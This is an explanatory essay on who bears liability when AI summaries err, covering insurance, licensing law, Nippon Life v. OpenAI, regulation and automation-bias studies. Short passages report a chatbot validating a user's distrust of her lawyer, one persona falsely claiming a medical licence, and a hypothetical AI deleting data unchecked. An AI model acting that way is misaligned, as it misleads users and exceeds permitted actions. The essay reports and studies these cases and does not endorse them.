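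Suppose the firm's policy has a $50,000 excess, the part of each claim that the firm pays itself. The insurer pays the bank the other $450,000, then uses the firm's contractual rights to recover $60,000 from the integrator. If the insurer keeps that money, it bears $390,000 of the loss and the firm bears $50,000. The insurer has no greater rights than the firm had, so the integrator's liability cap also limits what the insurer can recover.

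Several related costs may remain with the firm or the lawyer:

- **Sanctions:** policies commonly exclude court fines, and often any order to pay the other side's legal fees as a penalty. A lawyer with a sanction like the $110,204.38 in *Couvrette* might have to pay it personally.
- **Dishonesty:** a lawyer who lies about having checked a citation can lose cover, though innocent partners often keep theirs.
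- **Promises to suppliers:** insurers may exclude liabilities that a firm has accepted in contracts for services it buys. The firm could therefore have no cover if it had to compensate the integrator.

Insurance also depends on where the firm practises. The Solicitors Regulation Authority requires English law firms to have cover of at least £2 million or £3 million per claim, depending on their legal form, and sets the minimum terms. Insurers can use only the exclusions those terms permit, and generally can't refuse a client's claim because the firm gave the insurer false information. They may be able to recover money from a partner who knowingly misled them, for example by falsely stating that the firm checked all AI output.

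Only two American states, Oregon and Idaho, require lawyers in private practice to carry malpractice insurance. Oregon's required coverage is $300,000 per claim, so the law firm would need additional insurance or its own money to pay the bank in full. In other states, a client's lawyer may have no insurance.

### AI exclusions and AI policies

Insurers find it hard to price the risk that one popular tool will make the same mistake for many customers at once, and some have responded by excluding AI from coverage.

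The most widely available exclusions come from Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add its generative AI exclusions to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation. Those policies would rarely have paid for a missed filing deadline, so the exclusions make little difference to the bank's claim.

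W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, went further in 2025 and drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. It excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI, and would probably leave a law firm without cover for the late filing. AIG and Great American asked American regulators that year to let them use AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them.

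A new exclusion can remove cover for earlier work, because professional indemnity policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, even if the mistake happened before it. Suppose a lawyer forwards a wrong summary in 2026 and the insurer adds an exclusion in 2027. If the client then claims, the firm may have no cover. In England, the compulsory minimum terms don't permit a general AI exclusion, but insurers can add one to any extra cover above the minimum.

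Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI failures. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy in April 2025 with underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Armilla assesses a system before insuring it, and the policy can pay when the system later performs worse than expected. For example, it might cover losses after a tool's accuracy on filing deadlines fell from 98% to 90%. But if the tool was still 98% accurate and the bank's deadline was among the 2% it got wrong, such a policy might pay nothing.

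## Who is responsible when no professional stands between the model and the public?

The bank in the late-filing example could at least sue its law firm, which owed it a duty of care and probably had insurance. A person who asks a chatbot about a deadline has no lawyer to catch a mistake or pay for it. The company that runs the chatbot has no professional licence to lose, and it usually tells users in its terms to check the answers.

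The chain is also shorter because OpenAI both trains the model behind ChatGPT and runs the product. It deals with the user directly, as Air Canada dealt with Jake Moffatt, which removes one obstacle the bank would face in suing a model provider. But Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own fares, which a customer could expect the airline to know, while ChatGPT answers questions about rules that OpenAI didn't set, and OpenAI warns that it can be wrong. No court appears to have ordered a model provider to compensate a user for wrong legal or financial advice.

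The saver whose app left a withdrawal charge out of its summary could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. If she had pasted the same terms into a general chatbot and got the same summary, she would have lost the same money, but the ombudsman could not have considered a complaint about the chatbot.

### Where legal information becomes legal practice

US states ban unlicensed people from practising law, except when they represent themselves. The ban was originally meant to protect clients. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes an 1841 case in which the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a document signed by a party's unlicensed agent. The court said the restriction protected the party from the ignorance of "pretenders".

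The ban on practising law without a licence has usually not covered general information. In 1967 New York's highest court let Norman Dacey sell *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions, because he was not advising any particular reader. Software is less clearly outside the ban. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that a company had practised law through a website that prepared bankruptcy papers, partly because the software chose which legal exemptions each customer would claim. A federal judge in Texas had ruled similarly in 1999 on a program called Quicken Family Lawyer, but the state legislature then exempted software that clearly tells users it is not a substitute for a lawyer.

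A general-purpose chatbot can move from giving general legal information to working on a user's own case in one conversation. A tenant might ask how long people usually have to answer an eviction claim, which she could look up in a library book. She might then upload her court papers and ask for her deadline and a draft reply, which is work that people pay lawyers to do. The company built the same product to handle both requests, along with unrelated ones such as recipes and homework.

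The line between legal information and legal advice matters less in England, because anyone may give advice. A chatbot that explains a lease to a home buyer breaks no licensing rule, but the buyer can't take a complaint about it to the Legal Ombudsman, which deals with regulated lawyers.

### When financial information becomes regulated advice

A business in the UK generally needs the FCA's authorisation to advise people on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. A chatbot that tells a saver shares are usually riskier than bonds is giving general information, but if its next message tells her to sell a named fund, that is normally regulated advice.

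The FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny, while accepting that there are "genuine legal complications". One complication is that the AI company never set out to recommend a fund. But to a saver, a recommendation based on her age, pension and debts looks very much like what an adviser provides.

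American law has a similar gap. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court let a man publish investment newsletters even though the SEC had revoked his firm's registration as an adviser, because the newsletters gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice. That reasoning is hard to apply to a chatbot that writes a different answer for each user.

### The order against DoNotPay

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed at the level of a human lawyer and had not employed lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The FTC approved a final order in January 2025 by five votes to none. The order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and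 2023, and stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

The order was about advertising, so it did not decide whether DoNotPay had practised law. MillerKing, an Illinois law firm, tried to raise that question in a lawsuit, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm had not shown that it had lost any business to DoNotPay. The FTC's theory also works poorly against a company that says its chatbot is not a lawyer, even if millions of people use it as one.

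### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sells group insurance to employers. In January 2024 it settled a claim by Graciela Dela Torre for disability benefits, and she agreed never to bring the claim again. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her she couldn't.

In its complaint of 4 March 2026, Nippon Life (2026) alleges that Dela Torre uploaded her lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT replied that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case. The judge refused the motion because second thoughts were not a valid reason. She then added Nippon to a second lawsuit and filed 44 motions and similar documents in it, plus 14 requests for the court to accept facts as beyond dispute.

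One filing cited a nonexistent 2013 federal decision, "Carr v. Gateway." When Nippon's side asked ChatGPT about the case, ChatGPT gave the same false citation and a summary. The Illinois Supreme Court did decide a real *Carr v. Gateway* in 2011, also about arbitration, so checking the name alone would not have revealed the error.

Nippon wants $10.3 million, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*. Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, puts the cost of responding to the filings at $300,000.

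| Claim | Nippon's argument | OpenAI's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a contract | ChatGPT had been told of the settlement and helped Dela Torre break it | Software that predicts words can't knowingly induce anything |
| Abuse of process | OpenAI helped her misuse the courts | It had no such knowledge or intent, and her judge could deal with her arguments |
| Unlicensed practice of law | ChatGPT gave legal advice and wrote court documents | ChatGPT is not a person, and she was entitled to represent herself and use it as a tool |

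In its May motion to dismiss, OpenAI set out its defences and called ChatGPT a research aid that "advances access to justice", according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. Kalish accuses the company of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's legal help while describing it as a mere word predictor. The two descriptions are compatible, since a tool can be useful without understanding anything. But neither addresses Nippon's later argument, which is about OpenAI's own conduct in training the model and monitoring its use.

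Nippon's own chronology weakens the first claim. Dela Torre told her lawyer on 3 January 2025 that she wanted to challenge the settlement, before she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT. The chatbot therefore did not give her the idea, though it may have encouraged her and certainly made the filings easier to write.

"ChatGPT is not a person" is a weak defence to the claim of unlicensed practice, because Nippon sued OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and *Reynoso* shows that a company can practise law through software. A better objection is that the licensing rule is meant to protect the person who receives the advice, and Nippon was that person's opponent. Kalish also points out that a 1917 Illinois law bars corporations from providing legal services. That law seems a closer fit, but Nippon did not rely on it.

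The Stanford article treats the case as one about product design. It argues that whether a system provides legal information or engages in unauthorised practice depends on what the company builds it to do. On this view, neither accuracy nor disclaimers settle the matter, so a chatbot that never made a mistake could still break the rule.

The case was still pending in October 2026. If Nippon wins, a user's opponent could recover legal costs from the chatbot company, which would give such companies a strong reason to stop drafting court documents for the public.

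### Later suits, mostly about medicine

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies over a chatbot character called Emilie. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026) reports that Emilie allegedly told an investigator she was a doctor and gave an invalid Pennsylvania licence number. The company answered that its characters are fictional and that every chat has a disclaimer. Pennsylvania has a much easier case than Nippon, because a false licence number is hard to defend as information.

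Two other suits, both against OpenAI, involve claims of physical harm, so the rule against recovering purely financial loss would not stop them. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had in effect practised medicine by planning how she should reduce the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

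### People who represent themselves

Kalish cites two recent studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by self-represented people in the US. Self-represented people also account for most of the US entries in Charlotin's database.

Rule 11 also covers self-represented people, but judges can be more lenient with them about what counts as a reasonable inquiry. In *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone* (2024), the Colorado Court of Appeals found fabricated citations in a self-represented man's brief and only warned him and others about future sanctions. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a British taxpayer gave a tribunal nine invented decisions. The tribunal accepted that she had not known they were false and did not penalise her, though it criticised the waste of time and public money.

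Courts are not always lenient with people who have no lawyer. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), 22 of the 24 cases cited in a self-represented man's brief were fictitious. He blamed an online consultant who he thought was a lawyer. The Missouri Court of Appeals dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's legal fees, more than three times the median payment in the lawyers' cases.

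| | Lawyer | Self-represented person |
|---|---|---|
| What the court expects | Professional knowledge and a check of every source | The same signature, often with some allowance for inexperience |
| Fine or costs order | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of the case | Falls on the client | Falls on the person who filed |
| Professional discipline | Possible | None, but a court may restrict further filings |
| Someone else to claim from | The client can sue the lawyer | Perhaps the chatbot company, with no successful example so far |

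Unlike clients with lawyers, people who represent themselves can be fined for bad legal arguments, even though they usually know less law than a lawyer and may not have access to a commercial database. When they cite cases that don't exist, the opponent still has to pay someone to look for them, so a court can't excuse the mistake every time.

### Bills that would make the operator pay

New York's Senate Bill S7263 is the most direct attempt to make chatbot companies responsible. Its sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, argues that no law stops a chatbot from telling people it is a lawyer and then giving legal advice, according to Law Commentary's *New York Senate Bill Would Bar AI Chatbots From Giving Legal*.

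Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* describes a version of the bill that goes well beyond impersonation, barring chatbots from giving "substantive" answers that would be unauthorised practice if a human gave them. Users could sue for their actual losses, and for legal fees if the violation was wilful. A notice that the chatbot isn't human would not be a defence. The bill applies to whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not to a developer that only licenses the technology to someone else. OpenAI would therefore be liable for ChatGPT, while an integrator that built a public legal chatbot on OpenAI's model would be liable for that chatbot.

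Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that the bill would make courts guess where lawful information ends. Senators amended the bill in May 2026 to define "covered profession", but it went back to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

Even a clear liability rule could make companies refuse harmless questions. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's legal answers are wrong, one wrong answer in 20 causes a loss, and the average loss is $2,000. Expected liability is then 0.02 × 0.05 × $2,000, or $2 per question. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks ten legal questions in that time, the expected liability equals the entire fee. The company might improve its answers, but refusing legal questions would be cheaper.

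| Measure | Status | What it restricts | Law or finance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York S7263 | Not passed | Advice reserved to licensed professionals | Law, in the version Perkins Coie describes |
| Federal CHATBOT Act | Introduced March 2026 | Implying that a chatbot holds a licence | Both |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | Enacted 2026 | AI posing as a licensed mental health professional | No |
| Maine's therapy law | Enacted 2026 | Offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it | No |
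| Colorado HB26-1195 | Enacted June 2026 | Some uses of AI in psychotherapy | No |

The federal bill, which Alston & Bird also describe, would let the FTC and affected individuals enforce it. It is narrower than New York's because a company could comply by keeping its chatbot from claiming a licence, even if the chatbot still answered legal and financial questions. The enacted laws all concern mental health. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists Tennessee's, JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports Maine's, and the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26 1195* (2026) exempts self-help tools that disclose they are no substitute for clinical care and don't diagnose or treat disorders.

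### Garfield AI and the licensing approach

England has tried licensing an AI legal service as a law firm. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, which it called the first law firm to provide services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court.

Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry the same minimum insurance as other English law firms. A client who receives a faulty claim form can therefore pursue the firm without proving that software is a product or that a model provider owed a duty.

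The regulator also looked at how the firm would prevent errors. The system can't take a step without the client's approval, and it doesn't propose case law, because the regulator considered the risk of invented cases too high. Young planned to check every output at first and move to sampling later. The solicitors' checks matter more than the client's, because a client who is new to court procedure can approve a step without noticing that it is wrong. Sampling would test the arrangement, since some steps would then have only the client's approval.

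The approach suits debt claims because they follow a fixed sequence and rarely depend on difficult precedents. A solicitor can test a hundred kinds of debt letter in advance. It would be much harder to authorise a general chatbot this way, because nobody can test its answers to every legal question the public might ask.

### The FCA and chatbots outside its remit

The FCA's perimeter is the set of activities that need its authorisation. In July 2026 the Mills Review recommended that the FCA examine general-purpose models outside that perimeter within three to six months, by 6 January 2027 at the latest. The consulting firm Deloitte lists the subjects covered as savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt.

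A&O Shearman reports that in research for the review, 16% of consumers said they used AI for help with personal finance, mostly to summarise, explain and compare information. JURIST's *UK financial regulator publishes landmark AI review* quotes the finding that about 26% of people trust general-purpose tools for financial advice, with little awareness that they have no formal route to compensation. The law firm TLT is also concerned about competition, because a regulated firm has to meet rules on advice and promotions while an AI platform can influence the same customer without meeting them.

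The FCA has moved cautiously since then. On 2 September, Hughes reported that members of the House of Lords had pressed it on whether to regulate ChatGPT (*FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*, 2026). Eight days later, the regulator was considering a review of whether its perimeter should expand (Hughes, *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution*, 2026). On 19 October, it urged AI providers to make the limits of their chatbots' financial guidance clearer, and it was folding six of the review's seven recommendations into existing work (EconoTimes, *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*, 2026). It does not appear to have published any conclusions about the perimeter.

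Clearer limits would help people who don't know they lack protection, but they would not give anyone a right to compensation. Mills also recommended that the FCA consider asking for wider powers under the designated activities regime, which allows rules for a particular activity without requiring the company to become an authorised firm. That seems a better fit for a general chatbot than full authorisation. For example, the FCA could require tests of a chatbot's pension summaries without also supervising the recipes it gives.

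### Cheap help and lost protection

For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is no help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got too little legal help, or none, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. In Britain, only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, according to the Mills Review.

Whether a lawyer is worth the fee also depends on how much is at stake. Suppose a lawyer charges £600 and wins a certain kind of claim 80% of the time, while a free chatbot helps people win it 60% of the time. For a £1,000 claim, the lawyer's client averages £200 after the fee and the chatbot's user averages £600. For a £20,000 claim, the averages are £15,400 and £12,000. The lawyer is the better choice for claims above £3,000. These invented figures leave out court fees and the risk of paying the other side's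 costs, which would make a bad claim more expensive with either the lawyer or the chatbot.

They also assume that the user has a claim worth bringing. Dela Torre had already received correct advice from a lawyer, and on Nippon's account the chatbot helped her reject that advice. A lawyer must sometimes tell a client to stop and can face sanctions for filing a hopeless motion, whereas a chatbot company does not sign the motion and has a commercial reason to keep its users satisfied.

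The Mills Review's seventh recommendation is a free AI service for financial information and guidance, built on trusted sources and run in the public interest. Such a service could have an identifiable body in charge of its accuracy. A&O Shearman doubts that the FCA has made the business case, because the service would need public money.

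## Does holding the last human responsible work, and is it fair?

Courts, professional bodies and suppliers' contracts all put most of the responsibility for a wrong summary on the person who relied on it. In the late-filing example, that person is the lawyer. There are good reasons for this. The lawyer knew why the bank was asking, could have read the rule in a few minutes, and charged for getting the answer right. The integrator and the model provider did not know the bank existed.

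The arrangement also helps the client bank, which can pursue one firm without having to find out whether the search, the hidden instructions or the model caused the mistake. That firm has a licence to protect and probably has insurance. If three companies shared the duty to check, each might assume that another had done it.

These arguments assume that the lawyer has time to check. A firm that expected the lawyer to approve 100 summaries in an eight-hour day would leave less than five minutes for each. The lawyer could read any one of the rules but not all of them, so much of the fault would lie with whoever set the workload.

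### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) argued that the operator of an automated system can end up protecting the technology by taking the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. She called such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. The two junior pilots had spent most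 of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, and they failed to carry out a fairly simple recovery.

The lawyer in the late-filing example had much more control than either crew, because nothing prevented the lawyer from checking the rule and there was no emergency. Blaming the lawyer is therefore fair, but that doesn't mean the lawyer alone should bear the consequences.

Elish explains that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so only the pilot can be at fault for what happens next. A legal AI contract that makes the customer responsible for checking every answer has a similar effect, because the tool can give the wrong deadline and still meet the contract's terms.

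Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and she accepted that the operators' actions contributed to the accidents. She also gave the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and the blame fell on the manufacturer.

Within law firms, junior staff are more obvious candidates than partners for the crumple zone, where people take the blame for failures they had little control over. Courts have resisted shifting blame onto junior staff. In *Leiske*, for example, the court made the senior lawyer pay for leaving a check to others. Courts have done much less to stop blame passing from suppliers to lawyers.

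### Liability for everyone who could cheaply prevent the loss

The economist Steven Shavell, in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987), treats liability as a way to give people reasons to take care. The aim is to minimise the total cost of precautions and remaining losses. If two parties can each reduce the risk cheaply, a rule that makes only one of them pay gives the other too little reason to act.

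Suppose 200 law firms use the same research tool, and each asks it for 100 deadlines a year. The tool gets 1% of the 20,000 deadlines wrong, and each error that nobody catches costs $20,000. Reading the rule costs $50 of a lawyer's time and catches 90% of errors. The integrator could halve the errors by spending $100,000 a year on an automatic check.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining losses | Total |
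|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $4,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Integrator only | $100,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,100,000 |
| Lawyers only | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Both | $1,100,000 | $200,000 | $1,300,000 |

On these invented figures, the lawyers' checks matter most, which supports holding lawyers responsible. But the automatic check is still worth its cost, and if only the lawyers pay for errors, liability gives the integrator no reason to build it.

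Giving the integrator a fixed share of the losses might not be enough to make it add the check. If it always paid 30%, it would owe $120,000 without the check. With the check, it would owe $60,000 and spend $100,000, for a total of $160,000, so leaving the check out would be cheaper. Under a negligence rule, it would pay its 30% only if it had carelessly omitted a worthwhile precaution, so spending $100,000 on the check would save it $120,000. A negligence rule can therefore give a stronger incentive than a fixed share, if courts can tell which precautions were worthwhile.

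The market could solve this without liability only if law firms can tell that the automatic check works, because otherwise they won't pay for it. The check saves each firm an average of $1,000 a year, and the integrator could cover its cost by adding $500 to each subscription. But integrators generally don't have to publish their error rates, so firms may not be able to tell whether the check works.

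Another objection is that lawyers would check less if the integrator shared the liability. The law could avoid this by keeping the lawyer fully liable to the client and letting the law firm recover part of the damages from the integrator.

### Do professionals catch AI errors?

Holding the lawyer responsible reduces errors only if lawyers can catch them. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have planted errors in AI summaries and measured how many practising lawyers noticed. The closest evidence comes from law students and doctors.

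*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging legal experiment. A court gives a default judgment when the defendant does not respond. The researchers trained 66 law students to check whether debt collectors' court files met seven legal requirements. The students did half the reviews with an AI assistant that recommended an answer to each question and quoted the passages that supported it. The assistant's software had first confirmed that each quotation was in the file.

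Average accuracy rose from about 88% to 94%, and the assisted students were about 26% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on questions that unassisted students had answered correctly. For most of the requirements, students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone. The tool's design probably helped, because checking a quotation was much faster than searching a whole file. An integrator can design a legal research tool the same way.

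The students had up to ten minutes per case, while the Los Angeles court's lawyers have about four, and the files average 55 pages. In a sample of 92 past requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to prevent a judgment. The court had rejected none of the six. Its lawyers had the responsibility and the expertise, but very little time.

Doctors did worse when the AI advice available to them contained planted errors. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six invented cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's normal suggestions, and half could consult a version with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The second group scored 14 percentage points lower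 after statistical adjustment. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. A training course alone is therefore unlikely to make a law firm's checks reliable.

Time pressure can make errors more serious without making them more common. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and at least two weeks later with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate about 7% of the time. This happened no more often when the experts had to hurry, but their estimates were then further from the truth. Experts with more experience relied less on the AI.

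A record of correct answers may be more dangerous. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
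|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop those suggestions caused. But the result should worry anyone who checks a tool less because it has done well so far.

Seniority does not fully protect lawyers either. Restrepo and colleagues mention a King's Counsel, one of Australia's most senior barristers, who apologised to a court for citing nonexistent judgments in a murder case.

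People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of research on medical education. If lawyers behave the same way, they will check least carefully for the errors that take longest to find, such as an omitted exception.

Lawyers may still have good reason to use AI. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial, two newer kinds of AI tool significantly improved law students' work. The results were less even in University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, where some students who had started with stronger analyses made them worse by adding AI revisions. The lawyers' lower scores in the Vals AI tests don't show that they are poor checkers, because answering a research question is harder than checking one deadline against a rule.

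### What the court cases show about deterrence

If sanctions work, a smaller share of AI-assisted filings should contain fabricated citations. That share can't be measured by counting court cases, because lawyers' use of AI has grown too. US entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database grew almost 15-fold between 2024 and 2025. The share fell by about a quarter if lawyers filed 20 times as many AI-assisted documents in 2025 as in 2024, but roughly tripled if they filed five times as many.

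The number of recorded cases depends on four things:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with a fabrication × share that someone notices × share that a court discusses

Sanctions are supposed to reduce the second factor, but publicity about them may increase the third by prompting opponents to look harder. Case numbers could therefore rise even while sanctions were working, and the fall in cases during 2026 does not prove that sanctions work.

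Court cases show that sanctions don't deter every lawyer, but not how many they do deter. Liu and colleagues quote judges' view that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct", but a judge imposing sanctions sees only the lawyers whom earlier sanctions failed to deter, not those who started checking their citations. Even severe sanctions don't stop everyone. A federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from *Johnson v. Dunn* in 2025. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer for citing numerous nonexistent cases, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*.

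Fines alone give lawyers little reason to check. In the earlier example, an unchecked brief with 30 citations had a 26% chance of containing at least one fabrication. If courts caught every fabrication, made 27% of the lawyers pay, as in the US database, and charged each the median $3,000, the expected payment would be 0.26 × 0.27 × $3,000, or about $211 per unchecked brief. Looking up 30 cases can take an hour of a lawyer's time, which might be worth $300. The risks of losing the case and damaging their reputations probably deter lawyers more than the fine.

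Liu and colleagues note that some lawyers have told courts they did not have time to check. Sanctioning these lawyers doesn't give them more time, but sanctioning their firms might persuade managers to provide it.

Encountering fabricated citations may also make people more careful. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, those who had encountered them reported checking more often, according to *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026). Another possible explanation is that students who check more find more fabrications.

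A random audit would settle much of this. Researchers could sample filings from a court before and after it adopted a schedule of fines like Oregon's, look up every citation, and ask the lawyers whether they had used AI. They would also need to compare the results with those from a similar court without the schedule. If 1% of filings contained a fabrication, they would need about 4,700 filings from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.5%. Older filings would provide a baseline, because people made citation errors before AI. The AI checker that Liu and colleagues tested found more than ten human errors in briefs from 2012 to 2021.

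### Whom do mock jurors blame?

In American cases, a jury may decide how much fault each party bears. In November 2026 Nguyen and colleagues published an experiment on what people do when one of the candidates for blame is an AI system. They used 199 US participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, as mock jurors. Each participant judged two of four scenarios, which produced 398 records:

- **Fake kidnapping:** a fan cloned an influencer's voice with AI and other software and shared the recordings. A scammer used one to trick her husband into paying $100,000.
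- **Weight-loss plan:** a man gave his friend an AI diet plan and suggested fasting as well. The friend had a kidney condition, ignored the plan's warning to see a doctor, and ended up in hospital.
- **Leaked manuscript:** an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers. The author lost a $100,000 book deal.
- **Data loss:** an AI system deleted business data without checking first. The victim had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels.

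None of the scenarios concerned a lawyer's or a bank's summary. In the study, "deployer" means the company that developed and supplied the AI system, here called the AI company. In the late-filing example, the integrator and the model provider would share that role, the lawyer would be the user, and the bank would be the victim.

In the first phase of the experiment, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI company, the user and the AI system itself. In the second, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the third, participants learned some rules for turning fault into compensation and divided the fault again, while a calculator showed who would have to pay.

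In the first phase, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one scenario. They did so in about 40% of the records for the leaked manuscript and 37% for the data loss, but in only 16% for the fake kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan. The researchers had written the last two so that the AI company did not cause the harm.

In the second phase, the AI system's share had to go somewhere. Three participants who had given identical answers about the leaked manuscript moved it in different ways:

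| | Victim | AI company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | Not allowed |
| Participant B, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | Not allowed |
| Participant C, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | Not allowed |

A gave the AI system's whole share to the company. B increased everyone's share in proportion. C blamed the victim and the user more than before, and the company less.

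Nguyen and colleagues call the movement of blame to the victim or user "blame leakage" and measured it against two standards. Under the first, the company should take the AI system's whole share, and blame leaked in 71 of 97 records (73%). Under the second, a proportional increase like B's is neutral, and blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that some people favour the company, because the higher one assumes that a company should answer for everything its AI system does, as an employer answers for an employee's work. That assumption is reasonable, but the experiment did not test whether it is right.

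The results give some support to the idea of a moral crumple zone, though they don't show how a jury would judge a lawyer. In the second phase, the party with more duty and ability to prevent the harm received at least as much fault in 84% of the comparisons. The lawyer in the late-filing example had both, so jurors would probably assign the lawyer a large share of the fault even if they never thought of blaming the AI. Real jurors also discuss the case and hear arguments from both sides.

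The third phase tested whether jurors would change their findings to help the victim get paid. Under some rules, a small increase in a company's share of fault can push it over a threshold and make it liable for the whole loss. Only 10 of 258 records crossed such a threshold after participants learned the rule, compared with 3 of 131 when they had not learned it. One participant raised the AI company's share from 10% to exactly the required 51%, and justified this with an assumption that was not in the scenario. The researchers also found a small average shift of 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour.

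### Ways to share the responsibility

Four proposals would keep the lawyer's duty to check while giving other parties more reason to prevent errors or giving the lawyer more reason to follow a good procedure.

| Proposal | Effect in the late-filing example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers disclose error rates | The law firm learns how often the tool misreads deadlines | A good figure may make lawyers check less |
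| The tool checks its own citations | The lawyer sees the words "30 days" beside the summary | Checking only that the rule exists would miss the error |
| Careless companies and users are jointly liable | The bank could collect from the integrator | A court must first accept that the integrator owed the bank a duty |
| Lawyers who follow a set procedure get protection | None for this lawyer, who did not read the rule | The client could bear the loss if the protection is too wide |

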